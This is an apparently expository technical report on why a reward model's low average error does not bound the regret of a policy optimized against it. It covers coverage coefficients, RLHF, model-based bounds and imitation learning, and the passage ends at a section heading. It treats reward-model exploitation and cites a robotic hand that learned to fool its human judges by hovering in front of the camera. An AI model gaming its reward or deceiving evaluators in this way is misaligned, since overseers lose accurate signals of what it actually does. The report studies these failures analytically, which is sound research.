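# Why low reward-model error fails to bound the regret of optimized policies

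## Reward models, policies and the two quantities being compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions using a numerical score, called the reward, that measures how well they turned out. The system's rule for choosing actions is called the policy. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. People can tell a good summary from a poor one, for example, but they can't define a good summary precisely enough for a computer to check. Developers therefore collect human judgments on a sample of outputs, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and train a policy to score well under that model. They usually check the reward model by measuring its average error on data like its training data. That error can be tiny even when the resulting policy is the worst one available.

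### Fitting a reward and then optimizing against it

A policy, π, assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, or state. Lambert's simplest example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and a sensible policy turns the heater on with probability one below 70°F and zero otherwise. For a language model, the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the distribution from which the model samples its responses.

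The true reward, r, is the score the developers want the policy to earn. The reward model, r̂, is their learned estimate of r. The training distribution, D, is the distribution of state-action pairs (or prompts and responses) from which the judged examples came.

The standard procedure for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing the policy. The first two steps produce r̂, and the third uses r̂ in place of r. In the usual set-up, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes it, people judge only responses from the starting model, most often by picking the better of two.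 During optimization, r̂ alone scores the responses, and as the policy moves away from the starting model, these may be of a kind that was rare in the data used to fit r̂. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became the template, used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 to optimize against it.

Training recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and for mathematics and code they often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Learned rewards are still used, however. For example, the last stage of the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combines automatic checks with reward models fitted to preferences.

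This comparison assumes that r is well defined, which may not be true. Casper and colleagues model the human judge as someone whose desires are consistent with some reward function, then list ways this model fails. In one experiment they cite, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging two-dimensional video of it, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object because this looked like grasping to the judges. A designer can also specify the wrong reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such cases into proxies that weigh the right goals wrongly, capture a concept by the wrong measure, or measure over too narrow a domain. This report sets aside these problems of what to reward and examines estimation and coverage, where a policy can still do badly even though r exists, the judgments reflect it, and r̂ is close to it on average over D.

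### One step and many

The language-model case usually has one step. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set it out with a prompt x, a response y, a base policy that generates responses, a true reward that nobody observes directly and an imperfect reward model. (The base policy is also known as the reference policy, since optimization departs from it.) The value of a policy is its expected true reward,

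J(π) = average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π.

A response does not affect the next prompt, so the episode ends once r̂ has scored the response. In reinforcement learning, this kind of one-step problem is a bandit, or a contextual bandit when the prompt varies.

The Markov decision process is the standard model for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, playing a game or treating a patient. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state-action pair, and transition probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The number of steps is the horizon, H. When the process has no fixed end, theorists use a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away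 counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the discounted sum of rewards behaves roughly as though the horizon were 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

A policy in such a process determines how often each state comes up as well as what happens there. The occupancy measure records both. In the discounted form that Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use, it is

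d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t under π),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to one. With a fixed horizon there is one occupancy measure per step, and each is simply the probability of being at (s, a) at that step, as in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The occupancy measure is useful because it turns a many-step value back into a plain average:

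J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · average of r(s, a) over d^π.

The bandit is the special case with one state and γ = 0. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) treats it this way. Most of what holds for one step also holds for multiple steps, with d^π in place of the distribution of responses.

In a task with many steps, a policy can also leave the data by reaching unfamiliar states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a survey of learning from a fixed dataset with no new interaction, attributes the shift in distribution partly to the new states that a new policy visits and partly to maximization itself. One unfamiliar action can lead to a state in which every later action is unfamiliar too. An agent that gathers its own data can explore such states, but with a fixed dataset, D does not change after collection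 stops.

### Two averages over two distributions

Reward error is the average gap between r̂ and r over D, measured as either the mean of |r̂ − r| or the mean of (r̂ − r)². Huang and colleagues use the squared form, with responses drawn from the base policy. Fitting a reward model minimizes roughly this quantity.

Regret is the true reward that the optimized policy, π̂, leaves on the table:

Regret = J(π*) − J(π̂),

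where π* is the best policy or some other named policy worth competing with. The reward model does not appear in this formula at all. It matters only because it determines which policy π̂ is.

A short calculation shows where the two quantities come apart. Let Ĵ(π) be the expected modelled reward of a policy, with r̂ in place of r. Adding and subtracting terms gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

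The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest modelled reward of any policy. Regret is therefore at most the sum of the outer two brackets, which are the average amount by which r̂ underestimates the reward of π*'s behaviour and the average amount by which it overestimates the reward of π̂'s behaviour. Neither average is taken over the training distribution D, so low reward error on D limits them only to the extent that π* and π̂ behave like D. There is particular reason to expect that π̂ will not, because optimization selected it for high r̂, and r̂ can be high where it overestimates the true reward.

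*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences under the training distribution and how well it does so under the optimized policy. Because of this gap, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, judge a fitted reward by the true reward of the policy it induces rather than by its prediction error. In the common form of training they analyse, the new policy multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential function of its modelled reward, so a mild overestimate can cause a large change in behaviour.

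### A worked example

The smallest example has one state and two actions.

| Action | Probability under D | True reward r | Modelled reward r̂ | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| b | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mean absolute error is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The mean squared error is also 0.001, since the only error has size one. The reward model is excellent by either measure, but the policy that maximizes r̂ always picks b, earns zero reward, and has a regret of 0.9. In the decomposition above, the first term is 0 because r̂ gives the good policy its true value, the second is −0.1 because r̂ scores the bad policy 0.1 higher than the good one, and the third is +1 because r̂ scores the bad policy 1 above its true value.

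More generally, if b has probability p under D, the reward error is p and the regret is still 0.9, however small p gets. So the average error alone can't give a useful bound on regret. Where the error falls matters far more than its average size. If the same mean absolute error of 0.001 is spread evenly, so that r̂ is off by 0.001 on each action, the maximizing policy picks a and has no regret.

A fresh test set does not help much. A thousand new draws from D have a 37% chance of containing no b, in which case the measured error is exactly zero. If b appears once or twice, the measured error is 0.001 or 0.002, which is accurate but too small to cause alarm.

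Noise alone can make r̂ this wrong about b. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a similar example in which the best action always yields a reward of 1/2, and each of the others yields 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If an inferior action appears once in the data and happens to yield 1, its estimated reward is 1, so it ranks above the best action. They prove that for any dataset of at least 500 samples there are bandit problems in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data in expectation, but choosing the action with the highest average observed reward has an expected regret of nearly 0.3. A spurious pattern can have the same effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and an irrelevant component, and includes a two-point case in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even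 though the reward looked predictive in training.

The example is less realistic in assuming that optimization runs to the end. Practical training raises the probability of high-scoring responses gradually, and it has trouble doing so for responses it almost never samples. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, the usual method, for a simple class of policies with a single prompt and exact gradients. They prove that if r̂ and r differ only on responses that are sufficiently improbable at the start, then training on r̂ and training on r give nearly the same policy for a limited time. The longer that time is, the more improbable those responses must be, and the requirement tightens exponentially.

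Suppose the starting policy in the running example is D itself and the two actions share no features. Their equations then imply that b needs about 5,000 units of time to become as likely as a, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If b had started at a probability of 0.1, it would have needed about 66. A rare error can therefore stay harmless through a short run, but b still catches up with a eventually, and it does so sooner under a more thorough optimizer.

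### Why ordinary supervised learning escapes the problem

Low average error is a good guarantee in most of machine learning. Jiang and Xie point out that the error rate of a fixed classifier is easy to estimate from held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from the true one, the estimate from n examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. With a thousand examples, the estimate is within about 0.043 with 95% confidence. For a classifier that detects cats in photographs, this estimate is useful because new photographs come from the same source whichever classifier the engineers pick.

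Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, make that last condition explicit. Standard theory assesses a model by its expected loss on a distribution that is fixed and external to the prediction problem. They study what happens when deploying the model changes the distribution, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto a road it predicted would be empty. The loss after deployment is then the loss on the old data plus a correction for the change in the data, and a test on the old data measures only the first part. Reward learning has the same structure, but the developers change the distribution themselves by optimizing the policy against r̂, without anyone having to react to a prediction.

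The reward model in the running example, r̂, is accurate for evaluating the existing policy and fails only when someone uses it to choose a new one. Suppose a company wants to know how good its existing system is, and that system behaves like D. The true average reward is 0.8991 and the modelled average is 0.9001, an error of only 0.001.

More data from D would eventually fix the error in the example, since ten thousand judged draws would contain b about ten times and a flexible enough model would learn that b is worthless. If b's probability were one in a million, this would take millions of draws. Even unlimited data may not be enough, because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions that the reward model can represent. Unlimited data from the starting model then leads to the best available approximation on that model's responses,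 which may not be the best one on the optimized policy's responses. How much regret a given reward error can cause therefore depends on how much the policy differs from D. In the running example, the policy plays b a thousand times as often as D does. Theoretical results use ratios of this kind, called coverage coefficients, to relate reward error to regret.

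## From 2003: how data coverage turns reward error into a bound on regret

Coverage coefficients came from approximate dynamic programming, a family of methods that estimate the long-run reward from each state and use the estimates to improve the policy. Early guarantees for these methods depended on the largest error at any state. If the value estimates are off by at most ε everywhere, acting greedily on them is worse than the optimal policy by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). These guarantees are hard to use because regression minimizes average error and can leave a large error at a rare state.

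### Where the ratio came from

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the largest error with an average one and paid for it with a ratio. Their algorithm restarts the agent in states drawn from a distribution μ, which the designer chooses. It stops when no policy offers an average one-step improvement of more than about ε over the states that the current policy visits from those restarts. They prove that the regret of a policy with this property is at most

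ε/(1 − γ)² · max over s of d^π*(s)/μ(s),

with values scaled to the same range as rewards. Here d^π*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s. If it visits some state 50 times as often as μ does, a missed improvement there can cost 50 times as much as the average suggests.

One of Kakade and Langford's examples is a chain of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the policy gradient (the direction in which to adjust the policy) is zero. They point out that this estimate is quite accurate about the gradient's size, because the true gradient is tiny, but gives no information about its direction. Similarly, a reward model can be accurate on average but useless for choosing a policy.

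Munos's *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003) derived bounds from weighted mean squared error, which most regression methods minimize. In *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* (2005), Szepesvari and Munos described requiring good accuracy over the whole state space as "both unrealistic and unnecessary". Scherrer's *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) compared versions of policy iteration partly by the coverage constants in their guarantees.

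In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) simplify the original definition, which they credit to Munos. They assume a single number C such that ν(s, a)/D(s, a) ≤ C at every state-action pair, for every distribution ν that some policy can produce at some step. In their analysis, the amount of data a standard value-learning method needs grows in proportion to C. Because the method learns long-run values, they must also assume that the fitted functions can represent every intermediate target in the calculation. Fitting a reward directly doesn't require this assumption.

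### From reward error to regret

Suppose for now that the optimizer uses the real transitions, so the only error is in the reward r̂. Let e(s, a) = |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)|, and let ε be the average of e over D.

Dropping the optimizer's gain under r̂ from the earlier decomposition leaves regret at most the amount by which r̂ underestimates π* plus the amount by which it overestimates π̂. Both are errors in the estimated value of a policy, and for any policy π

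|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d^π(s, a) · e(s, a).

This sum weights the errors by how often π visits each pair, whereas ε weights them by D. Multiplying and dividing by D converts one into the other, a step that mathematicians call a change of measure:

Σ d^π · e = Σ D · (d^π/D) · e ≤ C_max(π) · ε,

where C_max(π) is the largest value of d^π(s, a)/D(s, a). This is the largest-ratio coverage coefficient, and it is infinite if π ever visits a pair to which D gives no probability. Applying the inequality to both policies gives the basic bound:

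Regret ≤ (C_max(π*) + C_max(π̂)) · ε/(1 − γ).

For one-step problems, γ = 0 and the last factor is ε. In the running example, ε is 0.001, the coefficient of the good action a is 1/0.999 (about 1.001), and the coefficient of the bad action b is 1/0.001 = 1000. The bound is therefore about 1.001, while the true regret is 0.9. Almost all of the difference is the 0.1 that the optimizer gained under r̂, which the derivation omits.

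Developers often measure squared error instead. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Applying it to the same sum gives

Σ D · (d^π/D) · e ≤ √C_avg(π) · √MSE,

where MSE is the mean squared error over D and

C_avg(π) = Σ D · (d^π/D)² = Σ d^π · (d^π/D).

The last expression is the ratio d^π/D averaged over the pairs that π visits, so this is the average-ratio coefficient. The bound becomes

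Regret ≤ (√C_avg(π*) + √C_avg(π̂)) · √MSE/(1 − γ).

An average can't exceed a maximum, so C_avg is never larger than C_max, and it can be far smaller. In the running example, a policy that plays b a tenth of the time has a largest ratio of 0.1/0.001 = 100, but its average ratio is only about 10.8 because it usually plays a. The reward model overestimates this policy's expected reward by exactly 0.1. The squared-error bound on that overestimate is 0.104 with C_avg and 0.316 with C_max.

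The average form dates from 2010, when Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári showed in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that the loss in approximate dynamic programming depends on the expected squared ratio. They argue that a huge ratio matters little if it occurs on a sufficiently improbable set of states. In their example, the data are uniform over a chain of 1,000 states and the policy drifts to one end. In the limit, the largest ratio approaches 1,000, while their coefficient approaches √1000, or about 32. Part of that gap comes from the square root in their definition, since the largest and average ratios are both 1,000 for a policy that stays in one state. The average form helps most when a policy visits poorly covered pairs only occasionally.

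### The policy that the reward model selects

The coefficients of π* and π̂ play the same part in the formula, but only that of π* is fixed in advance. Because the best policy π* doesn't depend on r̂, developers can try to cover it even if they don't know what it is, for instance by adding expert demonstrations to the data. The optimized policy π̂ depends on r̂, and therefore on the particular sample and its noise, so nobody can compute C(π̂) until the optimizer has finished.

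Maximization also favours policies that r̂ overestimates, and large overestimates are most likely to survive fitting where data are sparse. In the running example, the data cover the best policy almost perfectly, with a coverage coefficient of 1.001, but regret is still 0.9.

Theorists therefore distinguish single-policy coverage, a finite coefficient for one good policy, from all-policy coverage, which requires one for every policy that the optimizer might return. A guarantee for plain maximization, stated before training, generally needs all-policy coverage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work this out for one-step problems. If a policy gives a single fixed response to each prompt, its average-ratio coefficient is the average over prompts of 1/π_ref(y | x), where y is the response and π_ref is the policy that generated the data. For the policy that maximizes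 r̂, they take the rarest response to each prompt that any function in the fitted class could rank first. Calling the resulting average C, they prove that

Regret ≤ 2 · √(C − 1) · (root-mean-square error).

The restriction to the fitted class can make a large difference, because b's rarity does no harm if no function that training could produce ranks b first. The −1 appears because Lee and colleagues subtract the average error on each prompt before measuring, since adding the same amount to every response's score leaves the ranking unchanged. In the running example, their bound is about 2, looser than the earlier ones because it applies b's coefficient to both actions.

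They also analyse a rule that subtracts a penalty from policies with poor coverage. Its regret bound contains only the coefficient of the best policy, but applying the rule requires knowing π_ref and having a usable upper limit on the reward error.

For language models, developers can at least estimate C(π̂) after training, because they can compute the probability of any response under both the optimized and the reference model. They can sample responses from π̂ and average the ratio of the two probabilities. But a few samples with very large ratios may dominate that average, and the optimizer has already selected π̂ by this stage.

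### When every action has a minimum probability

Plain maximization is safe if D gives every action enough probability and the error is small enough for that D. Take one state, and suppose that every action has probability at least p under D. Let a* be the best action and â the one that maximizes r̂. If they are the same, there is no regret. If they differ, r̂ must underestimate a*, overestimate â, or both, by enough to close the gap between their true rewards:

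Regret = r(a*) − r(â) ≤ e(a*) + e(â).

Each of the two actions contributes at least p times its error to the average, so

p · (e(a*) + e(â)) ≤ ε, and therefore Regret ≤ ε/p.

An average error below pL thus guarantees a regret below L. The general bound would give 2ε/p, but here both errors count toward the same average, which removes the factor of two. The same reasoning works with several prompts if every response has probability at least p given its prompt, because the inequality still holds when averaged over prompts. For squared error, the bound is Regret ≤ √(2 · MSE/p).

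The threshold is exact in the running example. With p = 0.001, ruling out a regret of 0.9 requires an error below 0.0009. r̂ can rank b above a only if it overestimates b by more than 0.9, which by itself adds more than 0.0009 to the average error. The actual error is 0.001, just above the threshold.

So for any D that gives every action some probability, a small enough error is safe, but no single positive threshold works for every D. In the running example, making b rarer shrinks the average error towards zero while the regret stays at 0.9. Moving a's true and modelled rewards closer to 1 brings the regret arbitrarily close to 1.

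The order of the quantifiers separates the two statements:

- For every D with full support and every L > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that error below ε guarantees regret below L. This is true, with ε = pL.
- For every L > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that for every D, error below ε guarantees regret below L. This is false for any L below the full range of the reward.

In the true statement, ε is chosen after D and can depend on it. As D becomes more lopsided, p falls and the safe error falls with it toward zero. An error figure reported without information about D therefore gives no guarantee. For example, an average reward-model error of at most 0.001 rules out large regret if p is 0.1, but not if p is 0.0001.

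### Why long text breaks the condition

The minimum-probability condition is reasonable for a choice among ten advertisements but unworkable for text. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so the least likely response has a probability of at most 10^−470. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 this way would require an average error below 10^−471, which no finite test could establish. If the sampling procedure excludes unlikely tokens, as some common ones do, p is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

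Even a good response is improbable as an exact string. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each one a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 10^−30, and a policy that always returned it would have a coverage coefficient of about 10^30.

The coefficient is much smaller for policies that spread their probability as the reference model does. Suppose one in a hundred of the reference model's responses is excellent, and a policy samples only from those, in the same proportions. Every response it gives is exactly 100 times as likely as before, so both forms of the coefficient are 100. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, r̂'s average error on this policy is at most 0.1. Single-policy coverage is therefore a realistic assumption for text if the policy to be covered is this broad. All-policy coverage is not realistic, because an unrestricted optimizer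 could return a policy that puts all its probability on one extremely unlikely string.

These ratios are also too pessimistic if rewards depend on a few shared features, because they treat every response as unrelated to the others. Suppose r and r̂ are each a constant multiple of the same feature, the number of citations in an answer. If the root-mean-square number of citations is 2 in the data and the optimized policy averages 10, then the error in r̂'s estimate of the policy's average reward is at most 10/2 = 5 times its root-mean-square error on the data. The effective coefficient is 5² = 25, however improbable the individual answers are.

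With more features, the data must vary in every relevant direction. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) defines a coefficient of this type for a fixed pool of data in which only some items receive reward labels. This coefficient is finite only if the pool covers every feature direction that the optimal policy uses, and choosing different items to label cannot make up for a missing direction.

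The weakness of feature-based coverage is that it assumes a particular form for the reward. If readers value the first five citations and find the rest annoying, the true reward is not a multiple of the citation count, and the factor of 5 no longer holds.

### When the transitions are learned too

So far, the only error has been in the learned reward r̂. Many systems for robotics and games also learn a model of the transitions and train the policy in it. The policy can then exploit errors in the transition model as well as errors in r̂.

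The standard tool for this case is the simulation lemma, which bounds how far the value of a fixed policy can differ between a true and an estimated decision process. As *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it, if the reward is off by at most ε_R at every pair and the next-state probabilities by at most ε_P in total, then the value is off by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · V_max/(2(1 − γ)),

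where V_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, V_max is 100. A reward error of 0.01 everywhere then costs at most 1, but a transition error of 0.01 can cost nearly 50, because a wrong transition puts the policy in the wrong state for all the steps that follow. Regret is at most twice the total, since the lemma has to cover both π* and π̂.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the bound with separate coefficients for reward error and transition error, so that a developer can decide how to divide a budget between them. The reward error is again multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The multiplier on the transition error depends on how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly. The result holds only if discounting outweighs any growth in small differences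 between states from one step to the next. The bound held in all 525 of the paper's simulated cases. It was usually loose, with a median of about 65 times the actual gap, but in the tightest case the gap was 99.95% of the bound.

Neither bound contains a coverage coefficient, because both start from the largest error over all states and actions, and no policy can encounter a larger one. That largest error can't be determined from the average error on a test set. Timor and colleagues use mean squared error on held-out transitions as a stand-in for it when they measure how the reward and transition errors shrink with more data. In their synthetic environment, ten times as much data cuts the reward error by a factor of about nine but the transition error by only about a fifth. This suggests that rewards are easier to learn than transitions in that environment, but it is evidence only about average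 error.

They also prove that random noise in individual rewards that averages to zero leaves the policy gradient correct on average, whereas a systematic bias in the reward remains however many trajectories the developer averages over. The error in a fitted reward model is systematic. Noise in one label may have made r̂ overrate b, but once training has fixed r̂, b gets the same inflated score every time.

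Another way to avoid the coefficient is to measure the reward error on the states the simulator reaches. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates H steps for each candidate action and then scores the final state from 0 to 1. The error in a candidate's value is at most the average scoring error over those simulated final states plus H times the simulator's error per step. With 1% error per step, twenty steps can add 0.2. This bound needs no change of measure, but it requires knowing how accurate the scores are on simulated states, which may be unlike any in the training data.

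Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, keep the average error and reintroduce the coefficient. They assume a constant κ such that no policy of interest visits any pair more than κ times as often as the data do, and they bound the value error of all those policies at once by κ times a weighted average of the model error over the data. Their main analysis assumes the reward is known, and they then extend the framework to learning rewards and transitions together. They call κ the critical bottleneck because the guarantee is void if the data miss the states that an exploiting policy would visit. Choosing data that cover those states requires knowing which policies will exploit the simulator, and that depends on errors the simulator has only after training.

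## From 2010: imitation learning and errors that compound off the data

Imitation learning has the same circularity without a reward model. The learner is trained to act as an expert would, such as a human driver, from examples of the expert's behavior. Its mistakes take it into states the expert never visited, and those states depend on which mistakes it makes once trained.

The simplest method, behavior cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state the expert visited, so the training distribution D is the expert's occupancy measure. The learner sees no rewards, but regret can still be defined as the expert's true reward minus the learner's. Much of the literature states it as extra cost.

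### How one slip becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the regret of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, the learner's total cost over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most εH².

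If the expert is deterministic, the learner follows the expert's path until its first mistake, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in H steps is at most εH. After that, the learner may end up in any state, but it can lose at most 1 per step, or H in total. Multiplying the two bounds shows that its expected loss relative to the expert is at most εH².

Suppose a self-driving car leaves the track with probability 0.001 at each step. Its training data contain no examples of driving on the grass, so it never gets back, and each step on the grass adds 1 to its loss. Over 100 steps along the expert's route, the expected number of slips is 0.1. But when the car drives itself, the probability that it is on the grass at step t is 1 − 0.999^t, so its expected loss over 100 steps is about 4.9. Over 1,000 steps the expected loss is about 368, which is 75 times as large for a drive ten times as long.

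This car would have an error rate of 0.1% on held-out expert data, but its error rate is 4.9% on the states it reaches when it drives, counting every time step it spends on the grass as an error.

Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem that attains the bound, so a tighter proof could not remove the square. Ross and colleagues cite another such problem by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction becomes the input for the next. With an error rate of 0.001 and a length of 100, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

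The grass has zero probability in the expert's data, so the car's coverage coefficient is infinite and the bounds based on coverage give no guarantee. The car's expected cost is still at most εH² = 10, because a low error rate on the track limits how often the car reaches the grass.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

More demonstrations of the same kind would do little for this car, since a good driver stays off the grass. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels in the places where the learner goes:

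1. Record the expert performing the task and fit a first policy to the data.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, refit the policy to the whole set, and go back to step 2.

After N rounds, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In an optional version, the expert controls a share of the steps during data collection, and this share shrinks each round. Without the expert's help, a poor early policy can fill the dataset with states that no later policy will reach.

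The guarantee depends on measuring error at the states the policy itself visits. If the policy disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of those states, its extra cost is at most uεH, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most uHε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy in the class on all the states collected. They assume a strongly convex loss and, in the basic version, unlimited samples in each round. The proof uses the online-learning result that refitting to all past data does nearly as well, on average over the rounds, as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight.

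The constant u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If a competent driver could return the car to the track within three steps, u would be about 3, and an error rate of 0.001 on the car's own states would add at most 0.3 to the total loss over 100 steps. If the track ran along a cliff, u would be 100, and the bound would be 10 again. DAgger also can't help much if ε_N is large, which happens when no policy in the class can imitate the expert both on and off the track.

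Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and a human supplied the correct steering. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

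In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The stages averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units in length, and each round added 5,000 examples. DAgger's policy travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 when the expert shared the controls in the early rounds. The cloned policy's score stagnated, in part because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

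The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where each guess is only a small part of the input for the next. Cloning recognized 83.6% of letters and DAgger 85.5%.

DAgger is still used, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. DAgger's main drawback is that an expert has to be available throughout training.

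### When cloning avoids the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes ε as given, so it doesn't determine how much regret must remain after a given number of demonstrations, or whether another algorithm could do better. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, report earlier work showing that with N demonstrations and |S| states, the smallest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order |S|H²/N, even if it can query the expert during training. At each step, the learner has about an |S|/N chance of being in a state where it has never seen the expert act, and in the worst case it can't recover from a wrong guess there.

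They show that a learner who knows the transition probabilities can reduce the regret to |S|H^1.5/N, and that no algorithm can improve on the exponent of 1.5 if there are at least three states. For 100 steps, this is a tenfold improvement. Knowing the transitions lets the learner plan a way back to familiar states, just as a driver who has left the road can steer back without having practised that manoeuvre.

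Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the horizon entirely under other assumptions. They study cloning with log loss, the usual objective for training language models, which penalizes a policy by −log of the probability it gives to each of the expert's actions. Summed over a demonstration, these penalties measure how improbable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimizing them fits the distribution of entire trajectories. With n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

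Regret ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the class has a million policies, and there are 10,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the regret is then at most 0.014, whether a solution takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. Moving from the expert's distribution to the learner's therefore adds no error, and the regret is at most R times this probability. The older argument started from a per-step error rate and multiplied it by H. Standard theory doesn't guarantee a lower per-step rate when the demonstrations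 get longer, so the factor of H stayed in the bound.

This does not contradict the example of the car on the grass, where the cost grew with the square of the horizon because the slip rate stayed at 0.001 while the drive got longer. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the bound on the probability of any slip during a whole drive depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length, so the slip rate per step has to fall as the drives get longer.

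The result depends on four conditions:

- The policy class contains the expert, an assumption known as realizability.
- The steps share parameters, as they do in a neural network that applies the same weights at every step. If each step has its own separate policy, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H and the horizon returns.
- The total reward has a fixed range. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and regret grows linearly.
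- The expert is deterministic. For a randomizing expert the error generally shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H².

Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert gives no general advantage here. With a reward at every step, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of H/n, even when mistakes are easy to recover from and the problem has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Querying can still help in particular problems, and they construct one in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but a wrong first action is easy to correct.

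Their experiments trained networks to copy other networks of the same architecture, so realizability held. Regret stayed roughly flat as the horizon increased for a simulated walking robot and for the Atari game BeamRider. It rose with sequence length on a task that required closing nested brackets, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

### Limited learners and noisy experts

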